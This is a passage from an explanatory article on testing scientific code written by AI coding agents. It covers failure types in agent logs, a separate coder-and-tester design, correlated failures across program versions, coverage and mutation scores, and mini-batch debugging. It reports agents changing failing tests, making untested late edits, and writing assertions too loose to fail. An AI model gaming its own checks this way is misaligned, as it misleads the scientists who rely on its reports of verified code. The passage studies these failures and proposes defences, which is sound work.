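The agent made late edits in 15 cases (6.0%), changing the program after testing it and submitting the new version untested. In one case, after its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated permanent deformation, and the new version returned a negative total for a quantity that can only accumulate. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which checked that the last run had ended without an error but not that the run had used the submitted code.

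Ineffective assertions, which can't fail for any error that matters, were the rarest failure, with 11 cases (4.4%). In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the displacement it was testing. A program that returned zero everywhere would have passed the test, and the program the model submitted failed all six of the evaluator's checks.

These percentages are shares of the wrong submissions, not of all runs. The agents also submitted 677 correct programs, but the researchers didn't classify the checks behind those, and many may have had equally thin tests. The percentages therefore don't give the probability that an agent with poor coverage will submit a wrong program.

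A person reading an agent's log can look for each failure directly:

| Failure | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | All tests use one shape, one load or convenient values such as 0 and 1 | List the cases in the specification and require a test for each, including an irregular one |
| Generic checks | The agent declares the program verified after checking symmetry, sign or conservation, without comparing a number | Require at least one value from an exact solution or a reference implementation |
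| Shared error | A test repeats a formula from the program, or its expected value first appeared as program output | Have someone who hasn't seen the code derive the value from the specification |
| Changed tests | A test fails and the agent's next edit is to the test | Make the test files read-only, and allow a change only with a reason from the specification |
| Late edits | An edit to the program follows the last test run | Rerun every test automatically on the exact file submitted |
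| Ineffective assertions | The tolerance is as large as the expected value, or the test only requires a finite number | Feed the test an output of all zeros and confirm that it fails when the right answer isn't zero |

Making test files read-only has a drawback, because the error is sometimes in the test, as in the HelixForge project. The agent should be able to report a test it suspects is wrong, but a person or another agent should decide whether to change it.

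### A separate coder and tester

Three of the six failures (shared errors, changed tests and late edits) depend on one agent controlling both the program and the tests. Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried an extension of SimpleAgent that divides the work between two agents.

The coder and the tester both receive the specification, and each has its own conversation history. A round of work goes as follows:

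1. The coder writes the function. It may run its own code at most three times before it has to hand over a version.
2. The tester receives a compiled version, which it can run, but not the source code. It writes tests from the specification and runs them.
3. The tester sends the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests. The coder doesn't receive the test files themselves, so it can't easily fit the program to particular expected values.
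4. The coder revises the program, and the system runs all the tests kept from earlier rounds on the new version. The tester may add, rewrite or remove tests.
5. Only the tester can approve the final submission, and only when it has at least one test and all its tests pass.

The last rule prevents the coder from making late edits. Hiding the source code is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because Python's standard library includes a tool that lists the instructions in a compiled file. Anyone copying the design could run the program on a separate machine that returns only the program's outputs.

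Hamdi and colleagues paired GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and ran each pairing five times on each of the 17 tasks (85 runs). With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass@3 (at least one correct program in three attempts) was 97.6% and Pass^3 was 88.8%. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8% and 84.7%. The first pairing had the highest scores in the study, even though Fable did worse than Astra in the study's separate trial of test writing.

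In one run, Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like solid, without any helper functions, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹, and an agent working alone might reasonably have stopped there. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. In response to Astra's comments, Fable corrected the tangent (the matrix the solver uses to improve its guess at each iteration), and the number of failures fell to four.

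Astra then tested what happened when the whole boundary moved by the same amount. The interior should move with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative in one of the shape functions, the formulas that describe how displacement varies within each piece of the mesh. Astra hadn't removed any tests along the way, and the third version passed all 27 that had accumulated, as well as the independent evaluation.

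The test that exposed this second error was a generic check, one that any correct solver should pass. Such checks are worth running because they can reveal errors. The mistake in the 175 failed runs was to treat a pass as proof that the numbers were right.

### What the trial leaves open

Both pairings had a higher Pass^3 than either model had in single replies, where Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. But the models couldn't run code in single replies, and the study didn't test either model alone as an agent. The pairings therefore differed from single replies in at least three ways: the models could run and revise code, each had help from a second model, and coding was separate from testing.

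The ability to run code could account for much of the gain. Claude Opus 5's Pass^3 rose from 65.9% to 77.1% when it worked alone in SimpleAgent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 14.1% to 53.5%, but Pass^3 fell slightly for two of the six models. Because the results vary this much, it is hard to predict how well Astra or Fable would have done alone.

The number of correct programs also makes the gain look less certain. Astra wrote 70 correct programs out of 85 in single replies and 79 with Fable as its tester. Fable wrote 74 in single replies and 75 with Astra as its tester. Fable's Pass^3 rose by five points because its successes were spread differently across the tasks, while its Pass@3 fell from 93.5% to 91.8%. With only five trials per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

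Testing the effect of separation would take at least two more experiments with the same token budget. In one, Astra and Fable would each work alone as an agent. In the other, one model would play both roles with separate histories, which would distinguish the benefit of not seeing the code from the benefit of a second model. Hamdi and colleagues call their trial exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal computing resources. They designed the two-agent system after studying failures on the same 17 tasks, so new tasks would also help.

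The evidence for hiding the code from the test writer currently comes more from experiments with ordinary software than from those with scientific software. Konstantinou and colleagues varied what the test writer could see while keeping the model and the faulty program the same, so they can attribute the difference in results to seeing the code. It is reasonable to expect the same effect in scientific programs, where a wrong coefficient in the prompt can look as correct as a wrong condition in a Java method, but the size of the benefit there is still unknown.

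Every wrong program that the pairs submitted was a false pass, meaning that it passed all its tests and the tester approved it. There were six with Astra as coder and ten with Fable as coder. All six of Astra's and nine of Fable's came from two tasks. One was to implement the shape functions of the Specht triangle, a finite element used to model thin plates, and the other was to implement a complete plate solver that depends on the same formulas. The 15 models solved the shape-function task in only 4 of their 75 single replies. Separating the agents didn't help much when both found the same formulas difficult.

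### Why independent work can contain the same errors

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Some proposed having several teams write the same program from one specification and choosing each answer by a vote among their programs, a method called N-version programming. Some also proposed testing the programs against each other and accepting an output whenever two versions agreed. Both methods depend on separate teams rarely making errors that show up on the same inputs.

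*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

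Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 tests with more than one failure.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and so lead different people to the same mistake. Attending the same university didn't explain the shared faults, because all the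 ones they had found involved programs from both universities.

The result came from one application and from programs of at most about a thousand lines, so it may not apply more widely. It showed that calculations that assume versions fail independently overstate the benefit of using several versions, but it didn't show that using several is useless.

Programs written by coding agents also tend to fail on the same tests. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification and 48 programs written by agents, using several companies' models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages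 in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the common faults in their experiment.

Using a different model for the second program helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. Programs from different models were less likely to fail on the same tests than programs from one model, but they still failed together far more often than chance would predict. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for programs from a single model.

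These experiments compare programs with programs, while a tester writes tests. They apply most closely when the tester calculates its expected values with its own code, because it is then writing a second version of the program. If a coder and a tester each misread a specification one time in ten, independently of each other, both will misread it one time in a hundred. If an ambiguous sentence causes the misreadings, both could misread it nearly one time in ten, and the tests will pass if they misread it the same way. For example, a specification might give the rod's diffusivity as 1 without saying whether the unit is square metres or square centimetres per second. Both agents could assume square metres per second, whether or not the tester had seen the code.

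Using a second model as the tester is therefore sensible, but it can't replace expected answers from a source independent of both agents. Before either agent starts work, the scientist can ask both to list any ambiguous points in the specification. The scientist can then settle those points and supply a few expected values from an exact solution, a reference implementation or a published result. If the coder and tester make the same error, a test based on one of those values will still catch it, provided the test exercises the faulty part of the program.

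## Checking whether the tests can catch errors

A test can only catch an error in code that it runs. Coverage, the simplest measure of a set of tests, is how much of the program the tests run.

### Line and branch coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests. Suppose the rod solver contains the instruction "if the left end is insulated, set u₋₁ = u₁". A single test with an insulated left end runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the test doesn't cover the case where the left end is not insulated, so branch coverage for that decision is 50%.

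Neither measure depends on what the tests check. Two tests, one with an insulated end and one without, would bring both measures to 100% even if they asserted only that the result contains 21 numbers. The solver with half the diffusivity would pass these tests. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) warns that this matters especially for language models, which can write tests that run many paths but assert nothing that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.

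*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) counted weak assertions in open-source projects, defined as those that check only that something exists, has a certain type or meets a true-or-false condition, without fixing a value. About 14% of the assertions in tests written by agents were weak, compared with 12% in tests written by humans. The count is rough because it classes every use of Python's `assertTrue` as weak, even when the condition tightly constrains a value, such as a check that the midpoint lies within 0.005 of 0.3727.

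A test can be too weak or too strict. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the sorted copy can run every line of the function and still pass a version that reorders the original. If the specification doesn't fix the order of equal items, a test that demands a particular order rejects correct functions.

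### Seeded faults and the mutation score

A more direct check is to deliberately put one error, a seeded fault, into a copy of the correct code and run the tests on this copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. Otherwise it survives. The method dates from the 1970s, and tools now produce mutants automatically by rules such as replacing a plus with a minus.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Suppose the solver's loop continues while the step count is less than 100, and a tool changes "less than" to "not equal to". The count starts at 0 and rises by one, so both loops stop at 100. No test can kill this equivalent mutant, and the usual definition, given in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021), leaves such mutants out:

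mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person often has to read the survivors.

The table below applies six tests to the rod solver with 20 intervals, a time step of 0.001 and 100 steps. The correct solver passes all six:

- **A:** every temperature is a finite number
- **B:** the profile is symmetric and the rod cools
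- **C:** the midpoint is within 1% of 0.3727
- **D:** the observed order of convergence is between 1.9 and 2.1
- **E:** the midpoint is within 0.5% of 0.3727
- **F:** as E, but with α = 2, a time step of 0.0005 and a final time of 0.05

| Seeded fault | Midpoint at α = 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign in front of the update | Very large | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
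| New temperatures overwrite old ones during a step | 0.193 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Δt/(2Δx²) in place of Δt/Δx² | 0.610 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| One time step missing | 0.375 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| α left out | 0.372 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Not equal to" in the loop (equivalent) | 0.372 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
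| **Mutation score** | | **0/5** | **2/5** | **3/5** | **3/5** | **4/5** | **5/5** |

If the solver has no decisions besides its loop, all six tests have full coverage, but their mutation scores range from 0 to 100%. Tests A to D together catch only three of the five real faults, even though they include a comparison with the exact answer and a convergence study.

A symmetry check can help catch the second fault. The solver writes each new temperature into the array it is still reading, so when it updates a point, the left neighbour already holds its value for the next step. Heat then spreads about 1.7 times too fast and the profile becomes lopsided.

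Test F's perfect score applies only to this list of faults. A solver that ignored a nonzero end temperature would still pass all six tests. The tester should therefore draw the faults from the specification, by altering each coefficient, sign, boundary condition and step count in turn. Small edits like these imitate many of the errors that language models make in simulations fairly well. In the MOOSE study by Song and colleagues, for example, a wrong coefficient was the most common fault. Small edits are less suited to imitating a misread specification, which can change many lines consistently.

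### A missing time step

A loop that starts counting at 1 instead of 0 can stop one step early. With a spacing of 0.05 and a time step of 0.001, the correct 100 steps give a midpoint value of 0.3716, and 99 steps give 0.3753. The exact value is 0.3727, so the errors are 0.3% and 0.7%. Both programs pass a test with a tolerance of 1%, but the faulty one fails if the tolerance is 0.5%.

The convergence test misses the fault because skipping one step leaves the rod warmer by an amount proportional to the time step, Δt. Halving the spacing and quartering the time step reduces the faulty solver's error from 0.00263 to 0.00066, which gives an observed order of 2.01.

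*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) calls a survivor like this a tolerance fault, meaning that the mutant differs from the correct program, but by less than the test's tolerance. Tightening the tolerance kills more mutants but also rejects more correct programs.

The 0.5% test for the rod also rejects a correct program, a backward Euler solver. This standard method calculates each step's heat flow from the new temperatures instead of the old ones. On this grid it gives 0.3753, the same result as the solver that skips a step.

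Changing the input works better here than changing the tolerance. After a single time step, the exact midpoint value is 0.9902, and both correct solvers return it. The faulty solver takes no step and returns 1, so a tolerance of 0.001 now separates the programs easily.

Another option is to calculate the tolerance for each case. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested this on GPU kernels, the small routines that do the arithmetic of neural networks, often at low precision. An oracle that calculated its own error bounds killed 116 of 124 mutants that changed the results, while oracles with fixed tolerances killed 59 to 83.

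### Whether the scores predict real faults

Coverage and mutation scores are useful only if they indicate how well tests catch errors that nobody planted. Two well-known studies, mostly of human-written tests, cast doubt on whether they do. Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that coverage had little connection with effectiveness among test suites of equal size. Papadakis and colleagues later found much the same for mutation scores and the detection of real faults.

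Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated both studies with 101,123 generated tests. They used the same 318 Java methods from their work on misleading code. They compared 13 settings, using eleven models and running some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one test failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

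When the models wrote their tests from the repaired code, models with higher coverage and mutation scores found more bugs. Across the 13 settings, average branch coverage and average mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. Among suites from a single model, however, the correlations were weak, and for coverage mostly below 0.2. The scores may therefore help someone choose a model, but they are much less useful for comparing suites from the same model. Even the comparison between models rests on only 13 data points, and pooling all mutants instead of averaging by method lowered the correlation for mutation score to 0.62.

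The most important result for new scientific code is that coverage was only weakly connected with finding the bug when tests were written from the buggy version. This held however the researchers compared the test suites. They didn't calculate mutation scores for these tests because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the unaltered program, which excludes every test that has exposed the bug.

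A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the program, so it supports a claim about correctness only if the original program is right. Suppose the rod solver uses half the correct diffusivity and a test expects the resulting wrong value, 0.610. A mutation tool might delete the extra 2 and so fix the program. The test would then fail, and the score would count the mutant as killed.

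### Generated tests and human tests

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with developers' existing tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model's tests caught 20 of the bugs (69%), and the developers' tests caught five (17%). However, the model had a large advantage because its prompt could include the repair and a description of the bug, whereas the developers had written their tests before the bug came to light or independently of it. The experiment shows that a model can write a good test for a known bug, which helps to stop the bug from returning, but it doesn't show that models are better than developers at finding unknown bugs.

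Average line coverage was similar, at 88.5% for the generated tests and 84.8% for the human-written ones. Vathana and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage is a poor guide to fault detection. The figures support that conclusion only loosely, because they average over 52 tasks, of which only 29 involved a real bug.

Agents' tests and human tests performed more similarly in experiments with seeded faults. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), the average mutation score (the share of seeded faults caught) was 75% for Claude's tests, 65% for Cursor's, 55% for Codex's and 57% for human tests. The human tests caught 3.4 faults per test, while Claude's caught 0.24. Nearly 14% of Claude's tests and nearly 14% of the human tests were vacuous, meaning that they still passed when an empty stub replaced the code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not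 Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on a comparison that included the tests of pandas, a widely used data analysis library.

Agents did worse in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where they had to write tests from a specification. For most models, between 88% and 96% of the output was valid, but Claude Opus 5 had a mutation score of 55.5% and every other agent scored below 40%. Each benchmark seeds its own faults, so scores aren't comparable between benchmarks. The gap between valid and strong tests fits the wider literature. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found that running generated tests and repairing them from the error messages helps make them executable, but the effect on expected answers and fault detection varied between studies.

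### Joint test success in FEM-Bench

A test that always fails would kill every mutant, so a measure of test quality also has to count wrongful rejections. *FEM-Bench*, the finite element benchmark, does this with a score called joint test success. As Mohammadzadeh and colleagues describe the procedure, each generated test first runs on the reference implementation and must pass. It then runs on every known wrong version assigned to it and must fail on all of them. If a model writes m tests for a task, its score is

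s = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)/m,

where zⱼ is 1 if test j meets both conditions and 0 otherwise.

Experts wrote the wrong versions by hand. Some have a sign error or lack a physical term, and one returns random numbers. In a task that computes a beam's stiffness matrix, a wrong version swaps the beam's resistance to bending about its two axes. The matrix is still symmetric, so a symmetry check would miss the error, and the swap has no effect if a test gives both resistances the same value. The experts' test uses different values, 8 and 6, and compares individual entries of the matrix.

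In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues also reported how well their 15 models wrote tests for the 17 harder tasks. The models wrote these tests in separate trials from their programs, again in single replies without running code. These are the results for eight of the models, with the best tester first:

| Model | Joint test success (%) | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6 | 82.4 |
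| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7 | 52.9 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing programs, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote far fewer correct programs but ranked third at writing tests. Someone choosing a model to write tests therefore can't rely on how well it writes programs.

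All of Fable's tests succeeded on six tasks and none did on five, including all three versions of the plate-bending problem. Yet in the two versions where it received some or all of the helper functions, it wrote a correct plate solver in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra never correctly implemented the shape functions of the Specht triangle, but every test it wrote for them succeeded, probably because the known wrong versions in that task are easy to reject.

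A low score can mean that a test missed a fault or that it expected a wrong answer, and the joint score alone doesn't show which. A model that can't run its tests can't detect a mistake in an expected value. Fable could run its tests when Hamdi and colleagues paired it with Astra, which may partly explain why it worked well as a tester there. The scores also cover only the wrong versions that the benchmark's designers thought of, and don't measure how well a model catches its own errors.

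### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Tests written by experts also need checking. SciCode is a widely used benchmark of research-level programming problems in mathematics and the sciences, with tests prepared by scientists. In 2026 the strongest models all scored around 60% on its subproblems, and newer models hardly improved on older ones. For *SciCode-Verified*, published in August 2026, Hu, Deng and colleagues checked all 65 problems in the test set by working through the science again. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and found 262 defects in the rest.

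Of these, 192 lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions, affecting 58 of the 64 remaining problems. Only eight made a test too lenient, and the other 62 had neither effect. Recognising 150 of the 192 required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics, so a proofreader without that knowledge would have missed most of them.

The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was an expected answer that assumed a convention the problem hadn't specified, such as a sign that makes no difference to the final product. In 33 cases the expected answer was wrong, and in another 22 the test depended on a particular sequence of random numbers. Some tolerances were impossibly tight. One test allowed a relative error of 10⁻¹⁵, only a few times the rounding error of a single operation, and failed every correct program.

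One of the lenient tests resembles the rod tests that use α = 1. It checked the Lanczos method, which builds up a series of vectors to find a matrix's eigenvalues. The matrix and the starting vector were both symmetric, so the calculation could produce only four independent vectors, although the test specified six. The test did not properly check the method's last steps until Hu and colleagues replaced the starting vector with an asymmetric one.

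After the corrections, the scores of twelve models on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, with GPT-5.6 Sol going from 58.2% to 98.3%. Some of the gain comes from clearer questions, because Hu and colleagues added missing conventions to the problem statements as well as repairing the tests. They also reviewed their own corrections, without a blind check by outsiders. Even so, every model gained at least 29 points, which means that the old scores reflected flaws in the benchmark more than the models' ability.

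Seeded faults wouldn't have exposed most of these defects, because a test that rejects correct programs usually rejects wrong ones too. A better check is to run the tests on several correct programs that differ in ways the specification allows. For the rod, one could be the backward Euler solver. If a test rejects it, the tester has to loosen the tolerance, refine the grid or name the required method in the specification.

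## Getting a program to run by testing it on a small batch of data

Tests can't check a program's output if it crashes before producing any. In machine learning, the crash may come only after days of training, when the program first calculates a score. Running the program on a small batch of data can often expose the crash within a minute. AutoReproduce, the system that recreates published experiments, builds its coding process around such runs. Zhao and colleagues first described it in May 2025 and revised the paper in April 2026.

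### How AutoReproduce gets a program to run

Two agents share the work. A research agent summarises the paper and looks up three closely related papers and their code, because authors often leave out details that specialists take for granted. A code agent writes and debugs the program. Its work goes as follows:

1. **Inspect the data.** The code agent loads a mini-batch (a small sample of the data) and prints the shapes and types of the arrays.
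2. **Write the method.** It writes the model using this information, the summary and the related code.
3. **Run it.** It runs the model on the mini-batch.
4. **Diagnose any error.** If the program crashes, the agent looks for the cause and can print array shapes at points inside the model.
5. **Edit only the faulty lines.** It gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace, followed by the new code. The rest of the program stays the same.
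6. **Compare the code with the paper.** The research agent checks the code against its summary and reports mismatches, and the code agent revises until none remain.
7. **Dry-run the whole experiment.** The code agent writes the full program, including the real number of epochs (passes through the data), but adds early exits so that it finishes quickly.
8. **Clean up.** It removes the early exits and other debugging settings.

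Most of the errors came from mismatched array shapes inside the model. Suppose one layer of a picture classifier receives 16 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 4,096 numbers per picture. If the agent wrote that layer for 1,024 numbers, the program crashes on the first batch. The agent can fix this by changing 1,024 to 4,096 or by shrinking each grid to 8 by 8, which gives 1,024 numbers. Both programs run, but they are different networks, and at most one is the network in the paper. Running the mini-batch can't show which, so the comparison in step 6 is also needed.

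Cleaning up is risky because it changes the program after its last test, as the late edits did in the finite element study. If one early exit is left in by mistake, the program trains on only a few batches, ends normally and reports a poor score. It is safer to control the exit with a setting, such as a maximum number of batches, so that the dry run and the real run use the same file.

### How many programs ran

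Zhao and colleagues tested AutoReproduce on 13 machine-learning papers covering topics from medical images to differential equations. For each paper, they prepared a reference program and ran it themselves. Each system attempted every paper three times and so produced 39 programs. Depending on the language model, 76.9% to 94.9% of AutoReproduce's programs ran, compared with 2.6% to 23.1% for three other systems.

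They also measured how far each program's score was from the reference score:

gap = |P_ref − P_agent| / max(P_ref, P_agent),

where P_ref and P_agent are the two scores. A program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%, so the average gap mixes executability with the quality of the results. To separate them, let r be the share of programs that ran and g their average gap. Then

reported gap = (1 − r) + r·g.

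In AutoReproduce's best result, 94.87% of the programs ran and the reported gap was 19.72%. The programs that failed to run account for 5.13 points of that gap. The other 14.59 points come from programs that ran, so g = 14.59/94.87, or about 15%. The table shows the same calculation for the other systems. Its figures come from the paper's first version, except in the last row.

| System and model | Programs that ran | Reported gap | Gap among programs that ran |
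|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 2.6% | 99.6% | 85% |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 17.9% | 89.2% | 40% |
| Agent Laboratory, GPT-4o | 23.1% | 82.3% | 23% |
| AutoReproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% | 34.5% | 20% |
| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 89.7% | 30.1% | 22% |
| AutoReproduce, best result in the revision | 94.9% | 19.7% | 15% |

Agent Laboratory's working programs missed the reference by about as much as AutoReproduce's did in the first version. AutoReproduce's much smaller reported gap therefore came almost entirely from getting more programs to run. The comparison is rough because only nine of Agent Laboratory's programs ran, and they may have been for the easier papers.

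How much a 15% gap matters also depends on the task. For a classifier with a reference accuracy of 74.6%, it could mean an accuracy of about 63%, which is a serious shortfall. For an equation solver with a reference error of 0.0074, it could mean an error of 0.0087, which may not matter much. A program that performs better than the reference also has a gap.

The models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the June 2024 version, GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and o3-mini came out in January 2025. Newer agents do much better. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 tried to replicate four papers three times each without the original code. The agent had to list the claims it would reproduce, and an automated check prevented it from finishing until each claim had a recorded run and a comparison with the paper. All 12 attempts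 finished and matched all 158 listed claims. However, the agent chose the criterion for each match, and both the criteria and how close the numbers were varied between attempts at the same paper.

### What debugging added

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of AutoReproduce one at a time to find out which mattered, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one run per paper. Without debugging and refinement (the revisions that follow the comparison with the paper), the reported average gap rose from 31.6% to 88.8%. Over 13 papers, one program that matched the reference perfectly would bring the average down to 7.7 points below 100%, so at least two programs must have run. If the programs that ran came as close to the reference as AutoReproduce's programs usually did, there were about two of them.

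A language model also scored how well the code matched the paper, and this score barely changed, from 70.0 to 68.3 out of 100. The model rated code that had never run nearly as faithful as code that had, so a high score from a reviewer who only reads the code is weak evidence that the code runs. PaperCoder's results show the same thing. With o3-mini, PaperCoder's programs scored 90.4 on the papers' key points and AutoReproduce's scored 91.1, but seven of PaperCoder's 39 programs ran, compared with 35 of AutoReproduce's.

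Debugging made most of the programs run. In the paper's first version, removing only the refinement raised the gap from 34.5% to 36.4%.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare debugging on a mini-batch with debugging on the full data, so none of these experiments isolates the effect of the small batch. The main benefit is probably speed. Twenty attempts would take 20 hours if each took an hour on the full data, but less than four minutes if each took ten seconds on a mini-batch. An agent with a fixed time limit could then fix many more errors, but nobody has measured how many more programs run as a result.

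### When repair stops helping

AutoReproduce could make up to 20 repair attempts, but usually fixed its bugs within five to eight rounds. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, the May 2026 study of quantum solvers, a model wrote a solver, the system ran it and compared its result with a trusted classical solver's, and the model revised its code until the results matched or it had used ten turns. The table gives the percentage of solvers that were correct within one, five and ten turns, averaged over five models released between August 2025 and February 2026.

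| Problem | 1 turn | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into two groups (MaxCut) | 25.3 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| Magnetic spins (Ising model) | 29.5 | 78.5 | 88.0 |
| Energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Particles and fields on a line (Schwinger model) | 0.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Interacting electrons (Fermi–Hubbard model) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

For the first three problems, most of the gain came within five turns. Gains inevitably slow as fewer programs are left to repair, but the remaining ones also became harder to fix. For the Ising model, each turn from the second to the fifth fixed an average of about 26% of the solvers that were still wrong, compared with 11% from the sixth to the tenth.

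Repair achieved little at any point on the hardest problems. The type of failure depended on the model. For the hydrogen molecule, 91% of GPT-5.2's failed attempts ran but gave a wrong number, while in 92% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failed attempts, the model didn't produce valid code.

In half of the trials, the model received the correct value along with its own output after each failure. This made no significant difference, and *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* concludes that developers without a reference may also get correct solvers in a few rounds. The trials don't fully support this, because in both versions the system used the reference to decide whether to ask for another attempt. The model was therefore always told when its answer was wrong, but a developer without a reference wouldn't know when to ask again.

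Studies of ordinary software also find that further repairs soon add little. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten repairs in several existing tools, using three low-cost models. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain, and improvements were close to zero after the fifth to seventh. How the gains tapered off depended more on the tool and its feedback than on the model. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes earlier work in which the 15 attempts after the fifth added only 2.4% in total.

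Language models repair crashes more easily than wrong answers. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four attempts to repair their code on short Python exercises. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but about 45% of errors where the program ran but failed a test. The error message names the undefined name, but a wrong number could come from almost any line. The exercises were simple, so the rates themselves may not carry over to scientific code.

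A limit of about five repairs is therefore a reasonable default. If the program still fails, it may be better to sample a new one or check whether the specification is clear.

### What a small-batch run can't show

Running a program on a small batch is a poor test of its memory use at full size. Uncompressed colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 5 megabytes for a batch of 32 and about 150 gigabytes for a million. A program that loads its whole dataset into memory can therefore handle the batch but will crash on most computers when given the million. Training with larger batches than the trial used can also exhaust the graphics processor's memory.

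A short trial also can't show what happens late in a run. Suppose someone refines the rod's grid to 40 intervals but leaves the time step at 0.001. The step is now too long for the solver to be stable, and the fastest-growing rounding error grows about 5.4 times larger with each step. This error starts near 10⁻¹⁶, so the temperatures still look right after three steps. Some time after step 20 the error exceeds the temperature, and by step 100 the values have more than 50 digits. The program still ends with exit code 0. In machine learning, a short trial can also miss problems from a late change in the learning rate or a slow divergence.

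A programmer can plan the trial to include some steps that normally come late in a run. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), which builds tasks for research agents from chains of related papers, requires a short run on real data that covers training, evaluation, saving the model and resuming from the saved file. In its pilot, eleven image models each completed such a run on 512 pictures and resumed in a new process. A trial that stops after one training step would miss an error in the code that saves or reloads the model.

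A small batch can also miss rare data. If one record in 10,000 has a missing value that crashes the program, a random batch of 32 has about a 0.3% chance of including one, while a million records contain about 100. The programmer can add known awkward cases to the batch, such as an empty field or the longest sequence, but not cases nobody has thought of.

Scores from a small batch are too noisy to measure accuracy reliably. A fully trained classifier with a true accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 7.7 percentage points on 32 pictures, so it could easily score 65% or 85%. On 10,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.4 points. If the model has trained for only one step, its score is an even poorer guide to its final accuracy.

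### Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

Running a program on all of its data avoids these limits of a small batch, but doesn't show that the program is correct. In MooseBench, Song and colleagues' benchmark of MOOSE simulations, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described the wrong problem.

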